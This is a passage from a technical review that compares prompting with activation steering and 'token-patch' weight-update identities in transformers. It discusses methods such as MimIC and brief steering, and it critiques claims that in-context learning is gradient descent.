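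‖prompt's shift − steering's shift‖ / ‖prompt's shift‖

An exact copy of the prompt's effect scores 0, and a model without steering scores 1. Suppose the prompt shifts one token by (4, 0) and another by (0.5, 0), and a constant vector shifts both by (2, 0). The error is 0.5 for the first token and 3 for the second. The constant vector is far too strong for the second token, so by this measure it is worse there than no steering.

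For the sycophantic trait in Llama-3.2-3B, steering with a constant vector at one layer gave an average error above 1 at that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. At layer 26, the shift caused by a constant vector at layer 16 had begun to vary across tokens in somewhat the same way as the shift caused by the prompt.

This can happen because later layers respond to the whole state, not just the added vector. If an MLP applies max(0, ·), adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, while adding 1 to an input of 2 raises it from 2 to 3. The same vector can therefore affect different tokens differently one layer later. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens in this way. When they trained vectors for all layers together, each vector could also correct errors from earlier layers. This helps explain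 why constant steering in all layers had a low error and good trait scores.

Token-dependent steering in all layers came even closer to the prompted states. From layer 10 on, its error was lower than the error between prompts with equivalent instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte call this surprising, but the method was trained on replies to all five instructions. If the shifts from the five instructions scatter independently around their average, two of them are typically √2 times as far apart as either is from the average. A method that learned only the average shift could therefore have a lower error than the one between prompts.

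The constant and token-dependent methods also learned quite different vectors, even in layers where both came close to the prompted states. A vector that works well doesn't necessarily show what the prompt does in that layer. To find that out, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing the prompt's effect in one layer at a time while keeping the prompt for the rest of the run.

### Shifts with their own strength in every head

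Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, start from the gated formula for attention and approximate the parts that depend on the demonstrations. Their method, MimIC, is for models that take images and text. It replaces the output of each attention head with

A(x) + m(x)v, where m(x) = exp(f(q)) / (exp(f(q)) + Z(R))

Here q is the query, f is a trained linear function of it, and v is a trained vector. Z(R) is the sum of exponentiated scores over the remaining tokens, which the head computes anyway. m(x) can therefore fall as the text gets longer, like the real gate and unlike the strength in Heyman and Vandeputte's formula.

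For a context of one token, m(x) can equal the real gate exactly, because that token's score is a linear function of the query. The fixed vector v is a cruder approximation, because it replaces c(x) − A(x), which varies with the query even when c(x) doesn't. But each head has its own strength and vector, so the combined shift from a layer can still change direction.

In each training step, Jiang and colleagues gave the original model a question with random demonstrations and the modified model the question alone. They trained the modified model both to match the original's hidden states in every layer and to give the correct answer. With 1,000 training examples, Idefics-9B had these results:

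| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstrations | 29.3% | 30.5% | 63.1 |
| 32 demonstrations | 56.2% | 48.5% | 105.9 |
| LIVE | 53.7% | 46.1% | 112.8 |
| LoRA | 55.6% | 47.1% | 97.8 |
| MimIC with a fixed strength per head | 58.0% | 50.9% | 112.5 |
| MimIC | 59.6% | 52.1% | 114.9 |

VQAv2 and OK-VQA consist of questions about images. The caption score measures agreement with human captions. *LIVE*, an earlier method, uses one trained vector and one fixed weight per layer.

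Letting the strength depend on the query improved MimIC's score by 1.7 points on VQAv2 and 1.1 on OK-VQA. MimIC did better than 32 demonstrations even with fixed strengths, so most of its improvement must come from something else.

MimIC only partly reproduces the prompted model's internal states. At the first answer token, the average distance to the states of the model with 32 demonstrations was 42.97 for the unmodified model and 30.17 with MimIC, a reduction of about 30%. MimIC still answered more questions correctly than the model it was imitating, so the training on correct answers probably accounts for part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues report results from the best training epoch, which may slightly inflate them.

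The exact formula scales down A(x) by an amount that depends on the query, which the vector v can't do. Qiu and colleagues add this step in their method for image and text models. They estimate from the query how much attention the missing demonstrations would have received, then reduce the output from the question's own tokens accordingly. But their estimate ignores the remaining tokens' scores, which the real gate depends on.

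### Many directions at once

The weight changes that Woo and colleagues fit to each attention layer can steer in many directions. For a token with attention representation z (the joined head outputs before the output matrix), the added vector is

α(Σ σᵢ(z·uᵢ)vᵢ + b)

The vectors vᵢ are fixed directions, but each one's strength, σᵢ(z·uᵢ), depends on the token and can be negative. The vector b is the same for every token. With only one term in the sum and no b, the method would be much like Heyman and Vandeputte's without the max. Woo and colleagues report that the part that depends on the input accounts for most of the method's performance.

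They also compared it with six methods based on vectors and with Thought Patching, the static patches of Mazzawi and colleagues. The average accuracies on twelve classification tasks were:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstrations | 73.5% | 82.2% | 61.0% |
| Best vector-based method | 76.6% | 86.3% | 70.1% |
| Thought Patching | 70.8% | 84.7% | 56.2% |
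| Woo and colleagues | 80.7% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 78.6% | 87.9% | 68.5% |

Thought Patching made two of the three models perform worse than they did without demonstrations. On one set of science questions, it lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 87.0% to 45.7%. Using a matrix that depends on the input therefore doesn't guarantee success. Where the matrix is applied and how it is fitted also matter. Woo and colleagues change the attention output matrix and use regularization, while Thought Patching changes the MLP.

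The best vector-based method came within about a point of the new method on Gemma and Qwen. Classification suits vectors because the model only has to produce a short label. The required shift can vary more over a long reply.

### Changing a token instead of adding one

All these methods change the computation at the tokens where the prompt's effect would appear. Zhu and Zhu instead change an earlier token, which affects later tokens through attention. As described in the previous section, the changed token receives the combined attention of the original token and a prompt token, and its value becomes the weighted average of their values.

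Their theorem for one head assumes that some direction z changes the token's attention score but not its value. In symbols, W_V z = 0 and q·(W_K z) ≠ 0, where W_V and W_K are the value and key matrices and q is the later token's query. Let h_t and h_p be the states of the original token and the prompt token, and let p be the prompt token's share of the attention that the two receive together. The required change to h_t is

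r = p(h_p − h_t) + cz

The first term produces the right value. The number c then adjusts the score without affecting that value.

In the earlier example with the query (ln 3, 0), the original token had a weight of 1 and the prompt token had a weight of 3, so p = 3/4. Moving the original token's state three quarters of the way toward the prompt token's state gives the right value, (0.25, 1.5), but a weight of only exp(0.75 ln 3) ≈ 2.28. The term cz has to raise the score by 0.56 to bring the weight to 4.

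The condition is easy to satisfy for one head. If the model's width is 4,096 and the head's values have 128 entries, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged. With 32 such heads, each with its own value matrix, no direction may leave all the values unchanged. Zhu and Zhu give an example in which each of two heads has a suitable change, but no single change works for both. In another example, one change gives the right output in both heads even though it can't meet Zhu and Zhu's sufficient conditions, so failing those conditions doesn't rule out a match.

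The same r also works for the other queries in the matching set from the previous section. Outside this set, leaving out the division by √d, the error in the head's output is at most

D(2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖)ρ / 4

where D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, k_p and k_t are the two tokens' keys, W_K r is the change that r makes to the original token's key, and ρ is the query's distance from the matching set. The error also can't exceed D. If r changes only the first coordinate of the key in the example, the bound for the query (0, 0) is about 2.0, while the actual error is 0.56. The bound guarantees a good match for nearby queries but can overstate the error for distant ones.

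### Steering briefly, then stopping

A prompt ends before the reply begins, yet most steering methods intervene at every token of the reply. Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, is enough. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positive replies, writing polite replies, and giving the final answer to a math problem either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. For the first three tasks, Zhu and Zhu computed each steering vector from 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the answer formats, they compared math problems with and without the formatting instruction. They measured how often the model showed the desired behavior and how well it still answered general knowledge or math questions.

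Steering only briefly often had much of the effect of steering throughout the reply, and it preserved more of the model's general ability. When Zhu and Zhu varied the number of steered tokens on OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens made refusals somewhat more frequent but lowered knowledge scores further. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering had more effect on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box math answers, which makes an instruction not to box them harder to follow.

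Some of the advantage over continuous steering could come from the choice of strengths. For ordinary additive steering, Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before, and the best strength for continuous steering could lie between two of them. However, they got similar results with a second method, which rotates the hidden state toward the steering vector without changing its length.

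They also studied when one strong intervention can replace several weak ones. If a later token attends equally to k tokens, steering one of them k times as strongly adds the same amount to the attention output as steering all k, as long as the attention weights don't change. If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength. Each later token distributes its attention differently, so no single strength works for all of them.

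Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, provide further evidence for brief steering. On AxBench, vectors they trained to act on only a few prompt tokens did better than vectors that act on the whole sequence. Their training also sets each vector's strength, so users don't have to search for it afterwards. But Heyman and Vandeputte found little difference between steering both the question and the reply and steering only the reply, so the best positions to steer may depend on the method.

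The theorem gives a vector for a particular prompt, context and query, while the behavioral tests use an average difference between two sets of examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why brief steering works. On 100 safety examples, the average pointed partly in the same direction as vectors fitted to match prompted attention outputs, but this doesn't show that the average meets the conditions for a match.

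Zhu and Zhu also acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish equivalence during free generation, and they leave open how the effect persists after steering stops. In one example, steering the last prompt token made OLMo begin its reply with "Sorry", and it then refused without further steering. The model may have gone on to refuse because it had already written an apology, or because later tokens kept attending to the altered state. A test could separate these explanations by giving an unsteered model the same opening word and checking whether it refuses as often.

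## What follows from an exact identity and what does not

The identities exactly describe the shifts that an instruction causes, but most of the larger claims about prompting don't follow from them without a further premise. Steering can make a model polite without reproducing those shifts, so successful steering is weak evidence of what the instruction does.

### From equal outputs to the same computation

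Dherin and colleagues write that rank-one updates "naturally arise as the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning". In their introduction, they make the weaker claim that the prompted model gives the same output as a different computation "never performed on the hardware". They compare this to using continuous equations to study step-by-step optimization. Goldwaser and colleagues, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, also acknowledge that even if a context can be compressed into weights, it doesn't follow that the transformer executes an algorithm that does this.

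The weaker claim is correct, but the comparison with continuous equations is too generous. A researcher can solve such an equation before running the optimization and predict where its steps will go. Computing an exact token-patch requires the attention output from the prompted run, so in general the patch describes that run rather than predicting it.

*Paper notes*, a blog post about the theorem, calls the result "a bit trivial" in one dimension. Suppose the weight is 4 and the context changes its input from 2 to 3, so the output rises from 8 to 12. A weight of 6 would also give 12 on the old input. The weight has to grow by 50% because the input did, whatever caused the input to grow.

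A transformer with random weights can't learn a task from its prompt, but it still has a token-patch for every prompt, as long as A(x) isn't zero. Recurrent networks also have token-patches, though they tend to be worse at in-context learning. The existence of a patch therefore can't explain why trained transformers are good at in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues reply that "not all implicit dynamics are equal" and point to the unstable updates of their recurrent model. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the properties of particular patches, not on the theorem.

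Goldwaser and colleagues defend the result by showing that it has limits. An exact patch may not exist if a block ends with RMSNorm and a fixed scale vector. But their proof gives no reason to think such a model would be worse at using its prompt, since the attention output would still reach later layers through the residual stream. So a patch seems neither sufficient nor necessary for in-context learning.

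The location of a patch is no more informative. Patching the last block alone is enough in principle, and one can go further and patch the unembedding matrix U, which turns the final state into scores for the next token. If h and h_C are the normalized final states without and with the context, the required change is

ΔU = U(h_C − h)hᵀ / ‖h‖²

This rank-one matrix reproduces the context's whole effect on the next token. In the actual run, however, the context acts through attention layers throughout the model, not by editing the unembedding matrix.

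A stricter comparison is between how the models' outputs respond to changes in the input. Von Oswald and colleagues made this comparison for their regression models, and the forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* considers it their most important evidence. The responses of a single linear attention layer had a cosine similarity of 1 with those of a gradient step. For deeper linear models and softmax models, the cosine similarity with plain gradient descent stayed below 1. The post adds that even a perfect match between linear models means little, because a single matrix multiplication can compute the same linear function. A match shows that two models compute the same function, but not that they use the same steps to compute it.

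### Many mechanisms for one behavior

Even stricter tests may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity.

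They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if altering those neurons always affected the output in the same way as altering the corresponding step. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. The counts may exaggerate how much the interpretations disagree, because circuits that share most of their neurons still count separately. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem of many interpretations to disappear at scale should show why.

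A token-patch passes a much easier test than these explanations did, because it only has to reproduce the output at one token, and its intermediate weights don't have to correspond to anything in the prompted run.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion with different quantities and make identical predictions. On this view, one may describe a prompt as a weight update whenever that is convenient. But the description then gives no reason to expect a prompted model to behave like a fine-tuned one on other inputs.

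### From gradient descent to learning

Dherin and colleagues also describe the growth of the token-patch as gradient descent, with one step for each context token. They concede in a remark that any sequence of additive updates has this form. Suppose the weights change by arbitrary matrices G₀, G₁ and so on:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ

For any learning rate h, multiply each entry of Gᵢ by the matching entry of W, add up the products, and call the sum ⟨Gᵢ, W⟩. Now define the loss at step i as

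Lᵢ(W) = −⟨Gᵢ, W⟩ / h

The gradient of this loss is −Gᵢ/h, so a gradient step gives Wᵢ − h(−Gᵢ/h) = Wᵢ + Gᵢ, which is the original update. For example, a single weight that moves from 5 to 8 and then to 2 follows gradient descent with h = 1, first on the loss −3W and then on 6W. The same would be true if the numbers had been chosen at random.

The forum post makes a similar objection to the earlier derivation by Dai and colleagues. If we call one part of an attention layer "initial parameters" and the rest a "meta-gradient update", every transformer does gradient descent by definition.

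Dherin and colleagues say that the content lies in the structure of the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output and is zero when a token changes nothing. They also cite their construction in which linear attention follows the gradient of a squared error, and their experiment in which token-patches resembled fine-tuning updates. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say that their updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", because the updates can be written as gradient steps on a loss.

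The reply by Goldwaser and colleagues doesn't work on its own, because a loss like theirs exists for any updates. The structure of the gradient adds little support, since each update is defined as the difference between two patches and so must be zero when the attention output stays the same. The remaining evidence, from the construction and the comparison with fine-tuning, is real but only about small regression models.

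The loss in this supposed learning process contains A(x), so the loss changes with the query token, whereas a learner normally updates its weights before seeing the test question. Removing the context tokens one at a time gives a different sequence of updates with the same final output, and nothing in the forward pass favors one sequence over the other.

To claim that a model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, we need a loss we can write down before seeing the updates. The squared error in the regression construction is one such loss. Under this loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the gap between its label and the model's initial prediction, so an example the model already predicts correctly should have no effect. We could test this in a language model by comparing demonstrations it gets right unaided with ones it gets wrong. But even a demonstration with a predictable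 answer shows the model which format to use, so the test would have to control for that.

### From one token to a whole reply

Token-patches computed at the end of "Where is my parcel?" give the right first token of the reply. The next token has its own query, and it adds a key and a value that weren't there when the patches were computed.

In the example with one context token, the query (ln 3, 0) had the patch [[−0.75, 0], [1.5, 0]]. Suppose the model now adds a second token with the same query, the key (0, 0) and the value (3, 0), which attends to itself, the first token and the context. With W the identity, the input to the rest of the MLP is:

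| Run | MLP input at the new token |
| --- | --- |
| With the context | (0.8, 1.2) |
| Without the context | (2, 0) |
| Without the context, old patch | (0.5, 3) |

The old patch makes the second coordinate 3 when it should be 1.2. The patch's effect doubles because A(x) is twice as long as before, but the context's share of the attention has fallen from 3/4 to 3/5.

In a deep model, the new token's incorrect state produces incorrect keys and values, which all later tokens attend to. The incorrect state can also make the model choose a different word, after which the patched and prompted models continue different texts.

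Goldwaser and colleagues avoided this by computing new patches at every step, each standing for the prompt and everything generated so far. When the two models disagreed about a token, they made the patched model continue with the original model's choice. This is a sensible way to check the formulas, but it doesn't show how long the replies would stay the same if the patched model continued with its own choices. The simple patches in bfloat16 agreed with the original model on 87.5% of tokens. At that rate, a 20-token reply would match in full only about 7% of the time if errors were independent.

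Innocenti and Achour also note that their version is limited to one step of generation. To replace a prompt for a whole reply, one must predict the later corrections without running the prompted model. Using a static patch assumes that a fixed matrix can supply those corrections, which is an empirical claim about the model and the prompt.

### From the context shift to a contrastive average

Although an exact shift exists at every token, a contrastive average, the usual difference between mean hidden states on two sets of examples, may not find it. It can do so only if the shift is nearly the same at every token and the two sets differ, on average, only in what the instruction would change. If the shop's polite messages are also longer than its curt ones, the average will include the effect of length.

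Successful steering doesn't confirm these premises, because different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a linear approximation. Adding a small vector v to a hidden state changes the model's output scores by about Jv, where J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to that state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ change the scores by about the same amount. For instance, if Jv depends only on the first coordinate of v, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have about the same effect.

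But J varies from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent in general only if Jv₀ is zero for every prompt. The proof doesn't show that such a v₀ exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they made one steering vector by contrastive averaging over 50 pairs of prompts and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of replies steered with one vector never differed from those steered with the other by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

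The most striking case is sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect, which seems quite possible for vectors that point in roughly opposite directions. To rule this out, we would need to know how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered level.

Researchers can compute the context shift directly from two attention outputs instead of inferring it from behavior, so it isn't ambiguous in this way. But it includes everything the instruction changes at that token, and the algebra can't separate politeness from, say, a tendency to write longer replies.

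### Side effects, robustness and interpretation

A replacement that is exact in every layer and at every token has the same side effects as the prompt, because all later computation is identical. An approximate replacement has the same side effects only if it matches the prompt on the inputs where they appear. A vector that imitates "Answer politely." on customer questions could still affect arithmetic differently. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, even the same vector did more harm to general knowledge when applied throughout the reply.

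Robustness depends on how the output changes with the input, so two methods can agree at one input and differ at nearby ones. In the earlier example with one context token, changing the query changes the output computed with the context but not the output computed with a fixed token-patch. An instruction also has to compete for attention with later text, such as a customer's demand that the model be rude, whereas a constant vector keeps its full strength. That might make steering harder to override, but the vector also stays at full strength on inputs where it does harm.

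A patch can be interpreted only if its parts reflect something in the model and not just the researcher's choices. Many updates give the same output, so Goldwaser and colleagues have to choose among them. They prefer to make rank-one changes, to change matrices rather than the scale vector, and to spread the changes over many layers so that each one is small. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers, as does the choice of row in a rank-one patch.

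Dherin and colleagues also find it significant that ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, makes rank-one changes to MLP weights. But a rank-one change is the simplest way to change a matrix's output for one input, so this similarity is weak evidence that ROME's edits and the token-patch share a mechanism. A better test would be to state a new fact in the prompt, compute the token-patch, and compare it with ROME's edits for that fact and for unrelated ones.

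### What the identities support

The identities give steering methods an exact target, namely the context shift at each token and layer. They also show how close a constant vector can come to it. The best constant is the average shift, and the share of the squared shifts that it fails to reproduce is

Σ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖² / Σ‖δᵢ‖²

where δᵢ is the shift at token i and δ̄ is the average. For the three queries in the earlier tables, this share is 14% with one context token and 55% with two. One could measure it in a real model before training any steering vector. A high share rules out a close match in that layer, but steering might still work because later layers can compensate.

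Dherin and colleagues point out that the context shift also measures counterfactually what a piece of text contributes. Removing one sentence from a prompt and keeping the rest shows how much that sentence changes each attention output. But these contributions don't generally add up. When the example has two copies of the context token, removing both changes the attention output by (6/7, −12/7), but removing either one causes only an eighth of that change. So if a prompt says "Answer politely." twice, each copy can seem unimportant even when the instruction matters a great deal.

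The algebra also leads to predictions that experiments can test. Zhu and Zhu calculated how strongly one must steer a single token to imitate weaker steering of many tokens. They compared single-token steering with steering 128 tokens in OLMo 3 7B on 100 harmful requests. Of the strengths they tried for the single token, the predicted one brought the attention outputs closest to those from steering 128 tokens. They caution that this strength might not be the best in practice, because closely imitating continuous steering may also reproduce the harm it does to other abilities.

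Dherin and colleagues suggest monitoring the implicit gradients during generation as an early warning of hallucinations or mode collapse, where a model's outputs lose variety. The idea doesn't depend on whether the model is learning, since for a given query each gradient is determined by how far a new token moves the attention output. To be useful, the gradients would have to predict these failures better than simpler signals such as the model's confidence in its next token.
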